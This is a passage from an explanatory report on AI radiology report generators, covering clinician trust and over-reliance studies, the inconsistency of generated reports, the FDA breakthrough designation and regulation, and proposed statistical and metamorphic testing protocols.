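Clinicians can also blame a conflicting report on the image. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 12 UK radiographers trained in reporting to each judge 18 sets of arm, hand and shoulder X-rays. The AI's verdict of normal or abnormal differed from the radiographers' majority verdict on 4 of the 30 sets in the study. The radiographers had rated the image quality of all four as below average, so they could plausibly have blamed the images for the AI's differing verdicts.

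Some radiologists doubt themselves instead. For *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and had access to software that flags bleeding on head CT. Of these, 30.8% agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions.

In the survey, 50.8% of respondents trusted the software when it agreed with their interpretation, but only 3.1% (two people) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. If radiologists treat report generators the same way, one who sees an effusion in two equivalent patients will accept the draft that reports an effusion and correct the draft that reports none. The radiologist may never think of the two drafts as conflicting.

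However, the question was about the software disagreeing with the radiologist, not with itself. These radiologists also had a low opinion of the software. Only 18.5% found false alarms rare enough to be acceptable, and 29.2% would recommend keeping it. The 3.1% figure might be higher for a better system.

### Trust and reliance can come apart

Rainey and colleagues measured radiographers' trust in an AI separately from their willingness to change their judgement. The radiographers gave their own judgement first. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its verdict, and rated their trust from 0 to 5 after each. The less they agreed with the AI, the less they trusted it, with a correlation of magnitude 0.58 for the heatmaps and 0.37 for the verdicts. But they said they would change their judgement in only 2 of 216 cases, and might change it in another 35.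 Their trust had almost no correlation with their willingness to change (0.01).

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) found that incorrect results had a large effect on radiologists' decisions. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked without AI in the first session and received results from what they believed was an AI program in the other three. The researchers had actually chosen these results and made 12 of them wrong. The table covers only those 12 X-rays.

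| Session | Cancers missed when the "AI" said normal | CTs recommended for cancer-free patients when it said abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, suspicious areas boxed | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Each figure in the middle column comes from only 20 readings, because only four of the wrong results concealed a cancer and the analysis left out one radiologist who had seen through the cover story. The confidence intervals are therefore wide (21.5% to 46.9% for the 33.0% figure), but even the smallest rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

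The timing of the AI result may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Rainey's radiographers had committed to an answer before they saw the AI result, while Bernstein's radiologists saw it on the image as they read. Bernstein and colleagues also recorded what people did, whereas Rainey and colleagues asked what they would do. A generator that gives the radiologist a finished draft is closer to Bernstein's set-up. The teleradiology survey offers little reassurance, because only 6.2% said they looked less carefully after a negative AI result, but people may not know that they do it.

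Clinicians may also follow a system they don't trust. In Bernstein's study, radiologists ordered more unnecessary CTs when they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file, presumably because overruling it would leave a record. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 32.3% of respondents felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software, and one radiologist wrote that it could "potentially 'frame' me".

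Bernstein's results suggest that conflicting reports can also change care more directly, when radiologists trust the generator too much. A generator might report cancer in one patient and no cancer in another whose cancer is equivalent. If radiologists follow up nearly every cancer that the generator reports but miss 33% of those it reports as absent, only one patient will get a CT in about a third of such pairs. Without AI, at a miss rate of 2.7%, this would happen in about 5% of pairs.

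Other medical studies find that clinicians accept bad advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants gave lower trust ratings to incorrect recommendations than to correct ones, but they accepted half of the incorrect ones and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that clinicians who trust AI more are consistently more likely to accept its recommendations, and that they often can't tell correct ones from incorrect ones. So trust does affect reliance in general, even if it didn't among Rainey's 12 radiographers.

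### Consistency against accuracy

A direct test of Hou and colleagues' claim would have to vary the AI's consistency while holding its accuracy fixed. There seems to be no such experiment in medicine. The experiments above varied whether the AI was right or whether it agreed with the reader.

A study of how conflicting reports affect trust would not be hard to design. Two groups of radiologists could check draft reports for the same 100 X-rays, arranged in 50 equivalent pairs. Each group would see 20 wrong drafts. In the first group, the wrong drafts would be paired with each other, so that no pair conflicts. In the second, each wrong draft would be paired with a correct one, so that 20 of the 50 pairs conflict. Any difference in trust between the groups would come from consistency alone. Showing the pairs side by side to some radiologists and far apart to others would also show how much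 the effect depends on noticing the conflicts.

The closest existing experiments are about snow forecasts. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) had students advise schools on whether to close on a Wednesday, based on one forecast from Monday and another from Tuesday. Schools were supposed to close for six inches of snow or more. The two forecasts either matched or differed, and the second was either right or two inches off. The students rated their trust on a six-point scale after learning how much snow had fallen.

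The effects in the table are differences in average trust divided by a standard deviation (Cohen's *d*), so a larger number means a bigger loss of trust.

| Experiment | Students | Effect of inconsistency | Effect of inaccuracy | Trust if inconsistent but accurate | Trust if consistent but inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
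| 3 | 158 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Inconsistency reduced trust in all three experiments, but inaccuracy reduced it more, the opposite of the ranking Hou and colleagues propose. In the most direct comparison, shown in the last two columns, students preferred a forecaster who changed the forecast and got it right to one who stuck with a wrong forecast, although in the third experiment the difference could be due to chance.

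That third experiment is the most relevant to medical reports, because every inconsistent pair of forecasts fell on opposite sides of the six-inch line. A change from four inches to six reverses the decision, much as a change from "small effusion" to "no effusion" does. Inconsistency reduced trust far more than in the first experiment, where only half of the changes crossed the line. A contradiction about whether a lesion exists may therefore reduce trust nearly as much as an error does, while a small change in the lesion's reported size may have little effect.

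Trust didn't generally decline with repetition. Each forecaster was either consistent or inconsistent for six weeks in a row, and in the first experiment trust in the inconsistent ones fell steadily in only one block of forecasts. This is some evidence against a severe loss of trust over time, though six forecasts are far fewer than the reports a clinician would read over years of using the same software.

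Conflicting forecasts also changed the students' decisions. When the final forecast was four inches of snow, well below the threshold for closing schools, they closed them 9% of the time if the earlier forecast had been the same and 23% of the time if it had been different. A doctor faced with two conflicting reports might similarly order an extra scan to be safe.

The comparison with radiology is loose. A forecast can rightly change when newer data arrives, whereas a second report on the same X-ray has no new information. The students also learned the true snowfall within moments, while a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a report was right, or never find out. Someone who can't judge accuracy has to rely on other signs, and one of the few available is whether the system contradicts itself. This seems to be the best argument for Hou and colleagues' view, and it applies mainly to doctors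 who depend on the report because they can't read the image themselves. But the snow experiments give it only modest support, because inconsistency affected the students' trust less before they knew the outcome than afterwards (0.39 against 0.61 in the third experiment).

Research on chatbots also shows that people notice contradictions, but it doesn't separate consistency from accuracy as cleanly. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional model. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept an answer, whether the answer was correct or incorrect. However, 3 of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers contradicted themselves, and people accepted those answers less often than incorrect answers with a coherent explanation or no explanation. Since only incorrect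 answers had self-contradictory explanations, the study can't show how a contradiction affects trust in a correct answer.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that the effect of inconsistency depends on how people think of the system. Participants who had watched a video presenting language models as machines gave the same answer as the model 87.3% of the time when its response was consistent and 57.1% when it wasn't. The drop was smaller for people who watched other videos. How a hospital introduces a report generator to its staff might therefore affect how they react to its contradictions.

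### When losing trust is the right response

In Kim's experiment, the people who became suspicious of a contradictory explanation were right, because the answer was wrong. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system only as much as its accuracy on the case at hand justifies, and a conflict helps them judge that accuracy.

Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that a generator is good (it finds 95% of effusions) or poor (it finds 70%). By the formula for independent errors, the good one gives conflicting reports on 9.5% of equivalent pairs with an effusion and the poor one on 42%. If the doctor compares a single pair and finds a conflict, the probability that the generator is good should fall to

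$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.095}{0.5 \times 0.095 + 0.5 \times 0.42} \approx 0.18.$$

That loss of trust is steep but justified. But if the doctor has seen 20 separate pairs and remembers only that at least one conflicted, the probability should fall only from 50% to 46%, because even the good generator has an 86% chance of producing at least one conflict in 20 pairs. People tend to remember the conflict and forget the pairs that agreed. This might help explain why, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, clinicians' trust sometimes collapsed after they saw errors even though the system was performing as well as expected.

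Even clinicians who have lost trust in the reports should look at the X-ray again when two reports conflict about a finding. Suppose a generator finds 80% of effusions and wrongly reports one in 5% of patients without any, and its errors are independent between runs. If one run reports an effusion and another run on the same X-ray doesn't, the probability of an effusion rises from 23% (the MIMIC-CXR rate) to about 50%. It rises because this generator misses effusions far more often than it invents them.

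Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, found both effects in general readers. People who saw several inconsistent outputs from a language model rated the AI as less capable but understood the information better, most clearly when they saw two passages. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), a small study with ten outputs per question, found that some participants took agreement between the outputs as a sign of accuracy. Agreement can be misleading, as the tests without images showed, because a model that ignores the image also gives consistent outputs.

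When nobody notices that reports conflict, clinicians' trust stays the same, and it may be too high. A high trust score in a survey therefore isn't necessarily a good sign. The clinicians Shin surveyed rated their trust in the chest X-ray software at 64.9 out of 100 on average, and the radiologists at 66.5. Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024), in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, found that 25 of 47 Swedish breast radiologists would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree. Neither survey compared trust with how often the AI was right, so we can't tell whether these doctors trust it too much or too little. Högberg and colleagues also point out that there is no settled goal for trust.

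Many clinicians describe something close to calibrated trust when asked. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study in acute care, only 47% of respondents agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights. One nurse said "I only trust AI 50%" and described still working through the reasoning without relying on the AI. But checking every output takes time, and the main reason to have a report generator is to save time.

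### Radiologists contradict each other too

Clinicians already work with conflicting reports, because human readers often disagree. Rainey and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers. For a choice between normal and abnormal, the chance that two of the readers disagree about the same examination is

$$2p(1-p)(1-\kappa),$$

where $p$ is the share of all verdicts that were "abnormal". Since $2p(1-p)$ can't exceed one half, kappa alone sets an upper limit:

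| Radiographers | Examinations | Kappa | Chance that two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 0.581 | At most 21% |
| 7 | 12 | 0.410 | At most 30% |
| 12 | 6 | 0.228 | At most 39% |

These X-rays were selected, varied in quality and came without patient history, so disagreement may well be lower in daily practice. Chest X-rays are not obviously easier to read, though. *Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which radiologists missed about 33% of significant abnormalities on the chest X-rays of patients with confirmed disease. If two radiologists with that miss rate made independent errors, they would disagree on 44% of such abnormalities. The real rate is probably lower, because both are likely to miss the faintest lesions.

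A generator that finds 90% of lesions, and so conflicts on about 18% of equivalent pairs, would compare reasonably well with these figures. But clinicians' tolerance of disagreement between colleagues doesn't mean they should accept it from software, because doctors expect two people to differ and can ask a colleague why a report changed. A generator that contradicts itself on one image should be compared with a radiologist who unknowingly reads the same image twice, and agreement between different readers doesn't measure that.

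Disagreement between people can also be useful. In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram so that one can catch what the other misses. When they read independently, the second doesn't see the first one's decision. Double reading works because the two radiologists' errors are partly independent. If a hospital replaced both readers with two runs of the same generator, the reports would probably conflict less often, but both runs would tend to miss the same cancers.

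## Testing before approval and during clinical use

In the United States, companies may not yet sell software that turns a medical image directly into a draft report. Some radiology practices already use such tools, but only in approved research studies, as Palmer reports in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (2026). Products that practices can buy work differently. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes one that takes other AI models' findings from the image and writes them into the radiologist's template.

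The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is still working out how to regulate AI systems that draft reports from medical images. Nothing published so far suggests that developers will have to show how often a system's reports conflict.

### Designation is not clearance

Three such products have received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation. The first was Cognita's chest X-ray model in March 2026, and Aidoc's First Read followed in June. Harrison.ai announced the third in November. Its press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), says the software is for investigational use only.

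A breakthrough designation from the FDA gives a company more contact with the agency and a faster review, but not permission to sell the device. The FDA grants it before the company applies for marketing authorization. According to NIH's *Breakthrough Device Designation Requests* (2023), the evidence only has to support a "reasonable expectation" that the device will meet the program's criteria, such as diagnosing a life-threatening disease more effectively. FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* shows that about 16% of designated devices (210 of 1,320) had been authorized by June 30, 2026, and many of the others are still in development.

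No tool that drafts reports seems to have gained clearance since then. The FDA cleared a chest X-ray product from DeepHealth in September, but *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes software that marks suspected abnormalities and leaves the radiologist to write the report.

A breakthrough designation can also cover only part of what a product does. Aidoc's designation covers First Read only for detecting and describing four life-threatening findings, but the product is meant to describe more than 100, according to Reuter (2026) in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*.

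### What regulators have written about repeatability

In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023), the FDA statisticians Chen, Lu and Simonetti define repeatability as agreement between repeated measurements under the same conditions. Reproducibility is agreement under different conditions that the tester chose in advance, such as a different operator or machine. They point out that studies of either are inexpensive because nobody has to establish the correct diagnosis.

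The paper suggests measuring the spread of a continuous output, such as a probability. A basic report generator gives no probability for each finding, so a tester has to extract the findings from the text and count conflicts instead. The paper sets no pass mark, and its advice is not binding.

In a document for a November 2024 advisory meeting, the FDA noted that companies may intend generative AI products to give different outputs for the same input. The agency's main guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has an appendix on validating performance. In early 2026 the guidance was still a draft, and the FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it doesn't set a numerical limit on variation either.

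### What the clinical evaluations measured

The headline results from clinical evaluations are mostly about speed. In Harrison.ai's pilot study, reporting time fell by 49% when radiologists were shown a draft. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports an 18% gain in efficiency in preliminary data on Cognita's model. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* covers a much larger study, in which 52,230 CT examinations were read with or without a draft and the estimated saving was 5.7 minutes per report. Radiologists in that study chose when to use the draft, so some of the saving may reflect their choice of scans.

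None of these figures measures whether equivalent patients received matching drafts, but we can make a guess from another Harrison.ai result. Its drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, averaged over 14 kinds of finding. If errors are random, drafts for 47% of equivalent pairs with such lesions will conflict (2 × 0.63 × 0.37). Lesions that a radiologist has missed are probably harder to find than average, so the rate for obvious lesions should be much lower. But missed lesions are where a second reading matters most, and the draft would often help one patient in a pair and not the other.

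Palmer explains that companies usually validate radiology software on one finding at a time, but a drafting tool may describe thousands, each with a location, a severity and a change since the last image. Cognita's chief executive told her that testing each finding "would be infeasible". Size and location distinguish one lesion variant from another, but Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, has found them generally weak at measuring and locating findings.

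The FDA is funding one possible solution. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an 18-month project in which several language models will grade human and AI reports on about a million examinations and pass serious disagreements to radiologists. The project builds on GREEN, which can give a high score to two reports that contradict each other on the only abnormality. Cognita would also be developing a way to judge products like its own. But a collection that large must contain many equivalent patients, and comparing the draft reports written for them would take little extra work.

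### Testing without a right answer

Metamorphic testing checks a program when nobody knows the right output for a given input. The tester changes the input in a known way, runs the program again and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 still knows that it must equal the sine of π − 1.234. The invariance and sensitivity tests described at the start are both metamorphic tests.

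Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, apply the method to models that predict risk from patient records. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted risk for patient $x$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the same patient with one measurement made worse. The prediction should satisfy

$$f(\phi(x)) \geq f(x) - \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. If the change is irrelevant, the two predictions should differ by less than $\epsilon$ in either direction.

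Testers checked three heart disease models against five expected relations between input and output, using 61 test patients. The models had seemingly respectable AUCs of 0.849 to 0.900. But when the testers increased ST depression, a sign of heart trouble on an electrocardiogram, the expected relation failed in 77% to 87% of cases.

The problem may lie in the data rather than the models. In the original dataset, 139 of the 303 patients (46%) had heart disease, while Wu and colleagues list 54.5% as positive, so their labels may be reversed. Reversed labels wouldn't lower the AUC, because the models would be both trained and evaluated on them. If the labels were reversed, the metamorphic tests revealed a real mistake that the AUC didn't, although Wu and colleagues don't interpret the result this way.

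The pilot also shows that a failure rate can mislead when it is reported without the number of cases tested. When Wu and colleagues deliberately reversed the sign of every blood pressure reading, the AUC changed by at most 0.007 and the failure rate for blood pressure fell to 0%. The rate fell because a filter had excluded all 61 patients for having impossible readings, so no test ran.

The relation itself can also be wrong. One of the five required the prediction to stay the same when the patient's recorded sex changed, but sex is a risk factor for heart disease. Someone with clinical knowledge has to approve each relation before it is used in a test.

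### A protocol for a report generator

For a report generator, the relation is between the findings in the two reports. The tester should first freeze the software version and its settings, choose the findings to check (such as effusion, pneumothorax and lung nodule) and define what counts as a conflict. Because these findings are important, it is safest to treat a report that doesn't mention one as denying it. A labelling tool can screen the reports, but a person should read every apparent conflict and a sample of the apparent matches.

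| Test | What the tester does | Pass condition for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | Generates several reports on one image, with the settings the hospital will use | All reports give the same findings |
| Repeat images | Uses two images of one patient, taken minutes apart from the same angle | Both reports give the same findings, unless a radiologist sees a difference |
| Irrelevant changes | Rotates the image by a degree, adjusts the brightness slightly or changes the CT reconstruction kernel | The findings match those for the original |
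| Lesion edits with controls | Erases the lesion in one copy and edits healthy tissue in another | The finding disappears from the first report and stays in the second |
| Image removed | Sends the usual text with no image, then with a blank one | The system declines to write a report |

*Individual predictions matter* (Zech, Forde and Littman, 2019) cites a study of abdominal and pelvic CT in which radiologists disagreed with their own earlier reading 25% of the time. The repeat-run test should hold software to a stricter standard, because a developer can make it give exactly the same output every time it is run on the same image.

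Both runs of the repeat-image test need the same accompanying text. If the generator receives its first report as background for the second image, it may copy the finding from that report. A request for a better image should count as a pass when a radiologist agrees that the image is inadequate.

A radiologist should confirm that the lesion is still visible after each irrelevant change, since even a modest change in brightness can hide a faint nodule. Mirroring the image is a relevant change because it moves the lesion to the other side.

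The lesion test should count only erasures that a specialist accepts, and only lesions that the generator reported in the original image. Requiring a perfect score would be too strict at present, because the best commercial model in the erasure study still reported 41% of erased lesions. A fairer pass mark would be the error rate of radiologists who read the same edited images.

When the system is given no image, any finding it reports is a failure, including a normal one. A system that declines to report findings passes, but it may still ignore images when it has them, which the lesion edits test for. The edits also matter for the first three tests, because a generator could pass those by writing the same normal report for every patient.

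The protocol must also account for withheld reports. Chen and colleagues warn that a device can look more accurate if a quality filter discards difficult images, and they recommend a worst-case calculation that counts every discarded case as an error. Withholding reports would likewise make a generator look more consistent. If it withholds a report in 60 of 300 pairs and the other 240 have no conflicts, the tester should give both the observed conflict rate of 0% and the worst case of 20%, which counts all 60 pairs as conflicts.

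### How many pairs are enough

Even a test with no conflicts leaves some uncertainty. If the true conflict rate is $c$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent pairs is $(1-c)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $c$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$c_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 300 pairs, that is 0.99%. A quick approximation is $3/n$.

| Pairs tested, with no conflicts | 95% upper limit |
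|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One conflict in 300 pairs raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. A rule that allows no conflicts would also fail many good systems. A generator with a true rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would produce no conflicts in 300 pairs only 22% of the time. Developers who want a reasonable chance of passing need either a much lower rate or a larger test that allows a few conflicts.

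The pairs must be independent. Running 60 X-rays six times each gives 300 comparisons with a first report, but they come from only 60 patients, and one borderline lesion may cause several conflicts. The limit also applies only to the mixture of cases tested. If 30 of the 300 pairs show a pneumothorax, the upper limit for pneumothorax is 9.5%. If every lesion in the set is large and obvious, the result is weak evidence about small and faint ones, where most conflicts arise.

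A 1% limit on conflicting reports makes sense for repeated runs and for irrelevant changes to one image. It would be unrealistic for pairs of different patients with equivalent lesions, where the rate of conflict expected from accuracy alone is a better standard.

### When an update changes the findings

A pass under the protocol applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Zech and colleagues showed how much retraining can change a model, even when developers aren't trying to alter it. They trained a chest X-ray classifier 50 times with the same images, starting point and settings, changing only the order of the training images. They then ranked the 22,433 test X-rays by each model's predicted probability of a finding.

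| Finding | Spread of AUC across models | Average gap between an X-ray's highest and lowest rank |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.004 | 31 percentile points |
| Pneumothorax | 0.012 | 47 percentile points |
| Nodule | 0.011 | 49 percentile points |

(The AUC column gives the width of the range that contains about 95% of the models.) One patient's predicted risk of pneumonia ranked anywhere from the 48th to the 95th percentile, depending on the model. The AUC stayed stable because it averages over very many comparisons between patients, so when some patients rise in rank and others fall, the changes cancel out.

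The gap between the two most extreme of 50 models overstates the difference between successive versions, and many of these shifts in prediction would not move a patient across a decision threshold. Even so, a developer who checks only the AUC after an update wouldn't know which patients' findings had changed. Averaging the predictions of ten models cut the relative spread by nearly 70%, but averaging is easy with probabilities and much harder with written reports.

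An update can do far more damage if the new version learns from reports the old one generated. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained the report generator R2GenGPT on 9,781 chest X-rays. They then trained four further generations, each on the same real images paired with the previous generation's reports. By the fourth, agreement with the original model's findings on the same X-rays was close to chance level.

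The share of reports that were unique fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. The last generation therefore gave nearly every patient the same report, so it would score very well on consistency between patients. Reports of "no acute findings" in patients with serious disease rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The paper's figures for pneumothorax contradict each other, so the exact numbers may be unreliable, but the overall collapse is too large to be explained by a mistake in one label.

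This is a worst case, because no radiologist corrected the reports and no human-written ones remained in the training data. In related text-only experiments, He and colleagues found that keeping real reports in the training data slowed the decline. A hospital that trains a model on its own archive should therefore record which reports began as AI drafts and whether anyone edited them.

US rules already allow some updates without a new application. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can agree with the agency in advance on which changes it will make and how it will test them. More than 110 authorized devices have such a plan, according to Allyn in the *Daily Bulletin* of the radiology society RSNA. A plan for a report generator could limit how many findings an update may change on a fixed set of images.

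A drafting tool that relies on another company's model may change when that company updates the model on its own schedule. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* notes that the FDA has asked for views on this problem. A tool like Presto has a similar weakness, since its drafts can change whenever a practice replaces one of the detection models that supply the findings.

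### Monitoring after launch

The simplest safeguard is to keep a fixed set of cases and rerun them after every update. The comparison has to be case by case. Suppose the set contains 500 effusions, of which the old version finds 450 and the new one 460. Accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%, but that could happen in very different ways:

| | Fewest possible changes | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
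| Found only by the new version | 10 | 46 |
| Found only by the old version | 0 | 36 |
| Conflicts between versions | 10 (2%) | 82 (16%) |

In the second column, the update corrects 46 errors and introduces 36 new ones. A radiologist should review the 36 new errors, because users of the old version have had no reason to watch for them. If the generator's reports vary from run to run, the tester should also run the old version twice to see how many of the changes would have happened without the update.

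The fixed set loses its value if developers train on it or use it to choose between versions, so someone else should hold it. It also can't reveal problems caused by a new scanner or a different mix of patients. To find those, hospitals need to record the draft, the final report, the software version and its settings during daily use.

The records show how often radiologists change a finding, which is more informative than how often they change the wording. A rise in that rate for one finding after an update is a good reason to investigate. A fall could mean that the drafts have improved or that radiologists have started to accept errors, as they did in the experiment with false AI results. Independent clinicians can check which is happening by reading a random sample of images without the drafts. Innolitics lists a similar review of sampled cases and regular retesting against the original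 thresholds among the monitoring options in the FDA's discussion paper.

A hospital can also use the same records to find conflicts that nobody noticed at the time. It could search for patients with two X-rays a few days apart whose final reports both describe an effusion, but whose drafts disagree. Each match is probably a conflict that a radiologist corrected. When the final reports disagree in the same way as the drafts, either the fluid changed or the radiologist did not correct the error, and someone has to look at the images again to find out which.
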